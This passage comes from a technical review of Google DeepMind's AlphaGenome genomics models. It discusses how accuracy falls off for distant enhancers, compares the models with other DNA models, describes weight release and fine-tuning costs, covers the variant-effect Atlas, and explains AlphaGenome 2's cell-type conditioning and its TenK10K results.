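Distance is probably not the only problem. When Li and colleagues gave the Caduceus version each person's measured chromatin accessibility as well as their DNA, its average correlation on new genes rose from −0.003 to 0.129. AlphaGenome can predict accessibility from DNA, but its predictions of how accessibility differs between people had an average correlation of only 0.168 with the measurements. A model that misses these differences will miss some differences in expression, even if it connects enhancers to genes perfectly.

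### Enhancers in reporter assays

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* addresses distance more directly. It uses reporter assays in which a laboratory measured the effect of nearly every possible single-letter change in 15 promoters and enhancers, 20,549 variants in all. The preprint compares how widely AlphaGenome's predicted effects on expression vary at each site with how widely the measured effects vary. A ratio of 1 means that the two spreads match. These are seven of the 15 sites:

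| Gene | Distance from TSS | Predicted spread / measured spread | Correlation of predicted and measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 bp | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 bp | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 bp | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *IRF6* | 9.9 kb | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *BCL11A* | 58 kb | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 123 kb | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335 kb | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median ratio was about 2.3 at the eight promoters and 0.1 at the five sites more than 10 kb from the gene. A score of 0.1 can therefore be ordinary at a promoter but extreme at a distant enhancer, so one raw cut-off is unsuitable for both.

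Part of this decline would appear even with a perfect model. A reporter assay puts the enhancer right beside a reporter gene, while AlphaGenome predicts the enhancer's effect on the real gene, perhaps 100 kb away, which may well be smaller. The ratio of 0.1 therefore probably exaggerates the model's error. The preprint also uses the largest score from about 400 RNA-seq tracks instead of the one for the matching cell type, which could widen the predicted spread.

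A second analysis in the preprint compares AlphaGenome's predictions with each other, so it avoids the problem with reporter assays. For 4,800 control variants around 12 genes, the spread of predicted effects on RNA fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100 kb away, while the spread of predicted effects on accessibility fell only about twofold. The network evidently responds to distant mutations, but they change its prediction for the gene very little. Whether they should change it more depends on how strong the real effects are.

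Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger reporter assay in human neurons grown from stem cells (*Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*). They tested 38,968 variants in 270-base pieces of DNA and found a significant effect for 1,018, or 2.6%.

| Model | Input | AUC | auPRC (guessing gives 0.026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | about 200 kb | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
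| AlphaGenome | 1 Mb | 0.57–0.58 | about 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on these neurons | short | 0.58 | 0.064 |
| AlphaGenome's encoder, trained on this assay | short | 0.78 | 0.27 |

AlphaGenome's longer window could not help here, as in any reporter assay, so the result is more useful as evidence about cell types. ChromBPNet was trained on accessibility data from the same kind of neuron, and it was much better at ranking real effects near the top. Salomon and colleagues averaged AlphaGenome's predicted changes over all modalities and cell types, which probably diluted neuron-specific effects. A score based on its most similar neuronal tracks might have performed better.

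The last row adds to the evidence from *AlphaGenome Encoder* that the model's local features are useful by themselves. The developers of that version kept the encoder fixed, trained a new prediction layer on the assay, and tested it on variants left out of training. Some of its advantage is unsurprising because it was the only model in the comparison trained on this assay.

### Other models with long inputs

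Evo 2 is a DNA language model that accepts up to 1 Mb of input, but its size makes inputs that long hard to run. Robson and Ioannidis ran the 7-billion-parameter version on two processors with about 33 kb of input and judged 1 Mb computationally infeasible. Li and colleagues limited the model's input to 64 kb for the same reason.

InstaDeep's Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3) trains first as a language model, then on laboratory measurements from 12 times as many species as Enformer and Borzoi. Robson and Ioannidis gave it about 33 kb as well:

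| Model | Input in the test | Accessibility | Conservation across mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 33 kb | 47.2 | 76.7 |
| NTv3, 100 million, language training only | 33 kb | 42.7 | 65.8 |
| NTv3, 100 million, both kinds of training | 33 kb | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| NTv3, 650 million, both kinds of training | 33 kb | 75.3 | 73.3 |
| Borzoi | 524 kb | 70.7 | 71.6 |

(The scores are correlations multiplied by 100. Conservation means how little a stretch of DNA has changed during evolution.)

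Training on measurements raised the smaller NTv3's accessibility score from 42.7 to 72.5, above Borzoi's, with an input one-sixteenth as long. This supports Avsec and colleagues' suggestion that future versions of AlphaGenome could build on a DNA language model. It does not show how NTv3 or Evo 2 compares with AlphaGenome at a full megabase, because AlphaGenome was not tested on these tasks and the other two models used short inputs.

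Other benchmarks leave the same gap. *GENEB* (2026), which covers many DNA language models, excludes tasks that depend on interactions over more than 10 kb because most of the models it tests accept less than 6 kb. One of them, HyenaDNA, can take a million tokens, but none of the benchmark's tasks is likely to benefit from such a long input.

*The Dark Regulome* (2026) examined distance in language models. It removed 30,448 non-coding elements from the input one at a time and measured how much less probable the sequence near a gene's TSS became. Elements within 10 kb had an average influence of about 0.21 on its scale, and those further away had less than 0.001. But a language model only has to predict letters, and an enhancer 100 kb away may help little with that even if it strongly affects the gene. The sharp drop is therefore much weaker evidence about how far regulation extends than about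 what these models learn.

### Two explanations

One explanation for these results is that AlphaGenome's window is long enough but its training data, with only one reference genome per species, contain too little information about distant effects. The other is that most of the regulation any model could predict from sequence is local, so a longer window would add little.

The second explanation accounts well for the success of short-input models on ClinVar and accessibility, and for the concentration of strong effects near *ABI3*. Evidence that long-range contact is common does not refute it. *Extending Sequence Length is Not All You Need* (2026) found that about 99% of genes in two cell lines have contacts more than 50 kb from the TSS. But it counted almost 200,000 contact partners for the median gene, at a median distance of about 50 Mb, and few of these can be enhancers that control the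 gene. It also reported that nearly every gene has at least one enhancer beyond 50 kb, but another model predicted these links.

Local regulation cannot explain everything, however. The CRISPR experiments confirmed some distant enhancers, and Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGenome underestimates their effects, although it ranks enhancers well. Limited training data are a plausible cause. Both explanations can be partly true, since distant effects may be a small share of regulation and still be larger than AlphaGenome predicts.

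Separating them would take two experiments. In the first, a laboratory could insert the same enhancer 5, 50, 200 and 500 kb from the same promoter in living cells, measure the gene's RNA each time, and repeat this for many pairs of enhancers and promoters. Comparing the measurements with AlphaGenome's predictions would show whether the enhancer effects it predicts shrink too quickly with distance. This experiment would vary the distance while keeping the enhancer the same, whereas a reporter assay removes the distance and a comparison of different natural enhancers changes the enhancer too.

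The second experiment would test whether better training data improve AlphaGenome's predictions for distant enhancers. Researchers would switch off thousands of enhancers at all distances, retrain the model on the results for some genes without changing its window or architecture, and test it on other genes. If its predictions for distant enhancers improved on the new genes, the original training data would have been the main limit. If the measured distant effects were mostly too small to reproduce, the local explanation would be stronger. If the effects were reproducible but the retrained model still could not predict them, that would suggest the limit is the architecture or that the rules differ from gene to gene.

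xDecoder improved only on genes it had trained on, so testing on other genes is essential. The CRISPR collection in *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* is a useful test set, but its 471 confirmed enhancer–gene pairs are probably too few to train a model of this size and still leave enough distant pairs to test it.

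## Released weights, the variant atlas and AlphaGenome 2

In January 2026, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome's code and parameters, which researchers need to retrain the model on new experiments. For the seven months before that, outside researchers could use the model only through an API, an online service that takes a DNA sequence and returns predictions computed on Google's machines. The service remains free for non-commercial research.

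Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends the API for analyses that need thousands of predictions. According to the software's page on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the API is probably unsuitable for more than a million. One person's genome differs from the reference at about 3 million positions, so scoring all of one patient's variants would exceed that number.

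### Downloading the model

The January release put the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and the parameters under stricter terms. According to Google DeepMind, only non-commercial organisations such as universities, research institutes and news organisations may use the parameters, and not on behalf of a company. The same terms cover fine-tuned versions and any model trained on AlphaGenome's predictions. TACC, a university computing centre in Texas, provides the software but may not pass on the parameters, so each user has to accept the terms and download the parameters separately.

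The download contains five sets of parameters, one for an all-folds model and four for fold-specific models. Hugging Face's *AlphaGenome PyTorch* recommends the all-folds set, which is the right choice for scoring mutations. To test track predictions for a region, a researcher should instead use the fold-specific model that held that region out of training.

In the test results published with the parameters, AlphaGenome's relative improvement over Borzoi on RNA-seq coverage is 28.2% at single-base resolution but only 4.6% in 32 bp bins. This fits the developers' view that much of the lead comes from exon boundaries that Borzoi's bins blur.

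Running the model on a full megabase takes about 35 to 41 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to a community benchmark by GenomicsxAI, so a 48-gigabyte card is enough. Google Cloud requires an A100 or H100 data-centre processor for deployments on its platform. In the benchmark, memory use above about 131 kb grew almost in proportion to the input length. Memory for attention weights would grow with the square of the length, so the single-base layers probably use most of the memory.

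### Fine-tuning on a laboratory's own data

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data. For example, if a laboratory has ATAC-seq data from a type of heart cell that AlphaGenome's tracks don't include, it could fine-tune the model to add an output for that cell type.

The method that needs the least compute freezes the trunk and trains only a new head. A head for one single-base track has 1,536 weights and a constant, and in the benchmark this training ran on a full megabase with 48-gigabyte GPUs. The method works only if the frozen embeddings already contain the information the new track needs. In the neuron reporter assay of Salomon and colleagues, for example, a new prediction layer on AlphaGenome's frozen encoder clearly outperformed the unmodified model.

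Training all 450 million parameters gives the model more freedom but takes far more memory. In the benchmark, a full megabase fitted comfortably on an H200 and only just on an H100. The limit was 524 kb on other 80-gigabyte cards and 262 kb on 48-gigabyte cards. A laboratory without the newest hardware may therefore have to shorten the input window to adapt the whole network.

As a compromise, adapters leave the original weights frozen and add a small trainable correction to selected layers. For example, a layer in AlphaGenome's transformer that expands 1,536 channels to 3,072 has 4.7 million weights. A common type of adapter reduces the 1,536 channels to, say, eight and then expands those to 3,072, which takes 8 × (1,536 + 3,072) = 36,864 weights, or 0.8% as many. The AlphaGenome PyTorch documentation covers fine-tuning, adapters and gradient checkpointing, a technique that saves memory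 by recomputing layer outputs instead of storing them.

If a laboratory fine-tunes the all-folds model and then tests it on "held-out" regions, the test will be too easy, because the trunk has already learned from other cells' ATAC-seq tracks in those regions. A fold-specific model avoids this problem.

### AlphaGenome Atlas: nine billion changes in advance

On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind published AlphaGenome Atlas, which Kohli and Avsec introduced as a database of predicted effects for every possible single-letter change in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion positions, each with three alternative letters, which makes about 9 billion variants. Researchers can look up a variant without running the model.

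Constantin (2026), in *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease*, gives the size of the Atlas but not the computing time. A rough upper bound follows from the speed of the model, which scores one mutation in less than a second on one processor:

9,000,000,000 seconds / 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 285 processor-years

A thousand processors would finish in about 104 days at most, and possibly much sooner. Scoring variants one by one takes two runs each, but neighbouring variants can share a window and its reference prediction, which cuts the number of runs almost in half. Running all 64 teacher models instead of the distilled model would raise the upper bound to about 18,000 processor-years.

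The Atlas takes up a petabyte, or about 111 kilobytes per variant, and is more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold database of protein structures. The full predicted tracks for one mutated sequence would take about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per value, so the Atlas must store condensed scores instead. Expression alone still requires a score for every gene in the window in each of 667 RNA-seq tracks, which comes to 13,340 scores if the window contains 20 genes.

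Each variant also has a single AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score to make the database easier to search. The score combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense, because AlphaGenome does not predict how a changed amino acid affects a protein. It covers both coding and non-coding DNA. The Atlas also includes a catalogue of more than 2,500 recurring DNA motifs.

The AVI scores are available as an 88.5-gigabyte file, small enough for an ordinary hard disk, and a separate file of combined splicing scores takes 20.6 gigabytes. Switzerland Omics (2026) notes that the AVI file lists a raw score and a "PHRED-scaled" one. By the usual convention, the scaled score depends only on a variant's rank:

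scaled score = −10 · log10(share of variants that score at least as high)

A variant in the top 10% scores 10 or more, one in the top 1% scores 20 or more, and one in the top 0.1% scores 30 or more. 90 million variants score at least 20. Most of them presumably cause no disease, so a high score is a reason to examine a variant more closely, but it doesn't establish that the variant causes disease.

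### Checks and cautions

Constantin describes two uses of the Atlas by outside groups. Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter applied it to the whole genomes of more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and found 22% more associations in non-coding DNA. When he restricted the search to the 1% of variants with the highest predicted impact, he identified 19 regions linked to body mass index.

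This filtering can help because studies of rare variants often have to pool many of them to find a statistical signal, and variants with no effect dilute that signal. But some of the additional associations may be false, so finding the same 19 regions in a second group of people would be stronger evidence than a higher count.

In the other case, Laura Covill's team at the Broad Institute used the AVI score to find a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates an incorrect splice site, and experimental screens confirmed this. Predicting splicing is among the model's best-tested abilities, so the result doesn't indicate how well the Atlas works for distant enhancers.

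In Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute, who was not involved, calls the Atlas "a great resource". The article also warns that the predictions are not always accurate. Ranking variants across the whole genome may add another problem, because the first AlphaGenome's predicted effects on expression shrink steeply with distance from the gene. Unless the AVI score corrects for this, a harmful variant in a distant enhancer could rank below a harmless one in a promoter.

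The Atlas also covers only single-letter changes to the reference genome. Its 9 billion variants don't include the four-letter deletion in *DLG1* or the leukaemia insertion near *TAL1*, two of the Nature paper's main examples. The Atlas also leaves out combinations of variants, such as a change that matters only in people who carry another one nearby. Researchers still have to run the model for all of these.

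Academic use of the Atlas is free. DeepMind plans to offer commercial access through Google Cloud but had not published a price when the Atlas came out.

### AlphaGenome 2: the cell type as an input

AlphaGenome 2 addresses the first model's difficulty in telling related cell types apart, which a longer window would not fix. The first model uses the same embeddings for every tissue. AlphaGenome 2 takes both DNA and a "condition", which is one tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state, and makes predictions for that condition only.

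PyTorchKR's *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the 78-page technical report, describes how this works. A list of 256 numbers represents the condition. For a standard tissue or cell type, the network looks the list up in a table that it learned during training. It then adds numbers for the species and passes the result to layers throughout the network, which use a method called FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation). For each channel, a FiLM layer computes:

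scale = tanh(a · c + a₀)

offset = b · c + b₀

output = scale × x + offset

Here x is the channel's value at one position after normalisation, c is the condition list after a simple transformation, and a, a₀, b and b₀ are learned. Suppose a channel detects the motif of a transcription factor that is active in liver, and x is 2. If the liver condition gives a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1, the output is 1.9. With a scale of 0.1 and no offset for the nerve-cell condition, the output would be only 0.2, and later layers would receive very little signal from the motif.

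At the start of training, a and b are almost zero, a₀ is 1 and b₀ is 0, so every condition has a scale of tanh(1), or about 0.76, and an offset of about 0. The network begins by treating all cell types alike and learns the differences from the data.

In an ablation, most of the gain came from supplying the condition to the encoder and transformer. Supplying it only to the decoder or the output layers gave almost no improvement over a model without conditions. One likely reason is that conditioning the transformer lets attention weights differ between tissues. In the first model, the attention weight between a promoter and an enhancer is the same in every tissue. In AlphaGenome 2, it can be high in liver and close to zero in nerve cells.

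The drawback is that predicting for many cell types is slow. The condition changes even the earliest layers, so the network can reuse little computation from one cell type to the next. Predictions for 100 cell types take 100 runs, whereas the first model predicts all its tracks in one.

| | First AlphaGenome | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 1,048,576 bp | 1,048,576 bp |
| Finest output | 1 bp | 1 bp |
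| Main design | U-Net with a transformer | Similar |
| Cell type | A separate output for each | An input, one per run |
| Training data | Bulk assays | Bulk and single-cell assays, DNA methylation |
| Normalisation | A form of batch normalisation | RMS and layer normalisation |
| Distance in the pairwise grid | Learned from distance thresholds | Rotary embeddings |
| Teachers in distillation | 64 | 8 |
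| Target for the student | One teacher's prediction per processor | Average of all teachers |

AlphaGenome 2 keeps the first model's input window, resolution and overall network architecture, but drops its fixed set of parallel outputs. The first model can predict a histone mark in a cell type only if a laboratory has measured that mark there, because otherwise it has no output for that combination. AlphaGenome 2 can combine any condition with any kind of output, so it can fill in missing measurements. These predictions are useful where experiments are difficult, but that difficulty also means there are often no data to check them against.

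### Training in four stages

Gayoso and colleagues trained the model as follows:

1. **Pretraining.** Eight models with different random starting points learn from the measured tracks. The data include methylation for 185 human tissues and cell types, and single-cell tracks from 36 human and mouse studies.
2. **Condition refinement.** Each model continues to train, but only its table of conditions and the layers that apply them can change. This probably sharpens the differences between cell types without disturbing what the network has learned about DNA.
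3. **Distillation.** A student with the same architecture learns to reproduce the average prediction of the eight teachers on randomly mutated DNA.
4. **Post-training.** The student's parameters stay frozen while a cell encoder learns to turn a cell's gene activity into a condition. The training cells come from a collection of 107 million human single-cell RNA profiles.

The last stage lets the model make predictions for cells not in its table. The encoder comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data into a short list of numbers and then restore the original. A second, small network converts that list into AlphaGenome 2's 256 numbers. A researcher can supply RNA data from up to 256 cells at a time and get predictions for their state without retraining the model.

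DeepMind tried this on cells from a study of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine, which the model had not trained on. *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* (Лищук, 2026) reports that the predictions distinguished activated T cells from resting ones and indicated that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disrupts gene activity more strongly in the activated cells. The first AlphaGenome could not have done this without fine-tuning, and its developers had excluded most treated cells from the training data.

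### The TenK10K test

The main evidence for better variant predictions comes from TenK10K, a project that measures gene activity in individual immune cells from so many people that researchers can find eQTLs (variants associated with differences in gene expression) separately for each cell type. The test covered 28 cell types, and the models had to identify which variants cause the differences in expression.

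| Measure | First AlphaGenome, fine-tuned on single-cell data | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal variants found at 90% precision | 16% | 30% |
| Direction of effect | 23% | 43% |

Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. In a hypothetical set with 1,000 causal variants, at the cut-off that gives 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 would make about 333 calls. Of these, 300 would be correct, so it would miss 70% of the causal variants. The first model would make about 178 calls, of which 160 would be correct. The gain in recall is reported as a doubling in the preprint's abstract, and the ratio is about 1.9.

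The second measure is less clear. *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026) describes it as the ability to tell whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. It is likely the share of variants for which the model predicts the direction at a fixed level of reliability, as in the Nature paper's eQTL test. It can't be simple accuracy, because guessing would score about 50%.

DeepMind fine-tuned the original AlphaGenome on single-cell data before the comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, because the improvement can't come merely from having such data. Several other things changed between the models, including the amount of data and the normalisation, but the ablation suggests that early conditioning was an important reason for the improvement.

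Precision depends on how many non-causal variants the test contains, so the same cut-off would produce more false calls in a search where causal variants are rarer. The test also used immune cells, which are among the best-studied cells in the body because blood is easy to sample. The model may do less well in tissues with little single-cell data.

Gayoso and colleagues also report that AlphaGenome 2 outperforms the fine-tuned first model at linking distant enhancers to genes. Both models take in the same megabase, so the first model evidently did not use all the information in it, and better conditioning and more data allowed AlphaGenome 2 to use more of it. As before, such a test measures ranking, not the size of effects.

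DeepMind's showcase example is a distant enhancer of the gene *ETS2*. A variant in this enhancer makes the gene overactive in gut macrophages, which contributes to inflammatory bowel disease. James Lee, whose team discovered this, told Nature that the model took 30 minutes to reach an answer that had taken his group a year and a half of experiments. However, the developers knew from his published work which gene and cell type to expect. The case shows that the model can reproduce a known mechanism, but a fair comparison of speed would require a mechanism that nobody had yet worked out.

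### What outsiders can and cannot examine

AlphaGenome 2 is available through version 2.0.0 of the API, which is free for non-commercial research, and some companies have access to a private preview. Google DeepMind has not validated the model for clinical use. It accepts inputs of exactly 16,384, 131,072 (labelled "100KB" in the software), 524,288 or 1,048,576 bp, and Google DeepMind recommends the longest for accuracy. Gayoso and colleagues have used the model to compile a catalogue of enhancer–gene links and scores for about 7 million variants across hundreds of human cell types.

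Google DeepMind plans to release the code and parameters only after a journal has published the paper. Until then, other groups can compare the model's predictions with their own experiments and shorten its input to see how the predictions change, but they can't fine-tune it, repeat the ablation of the conditioning layers, or retrain it on shorter windows.
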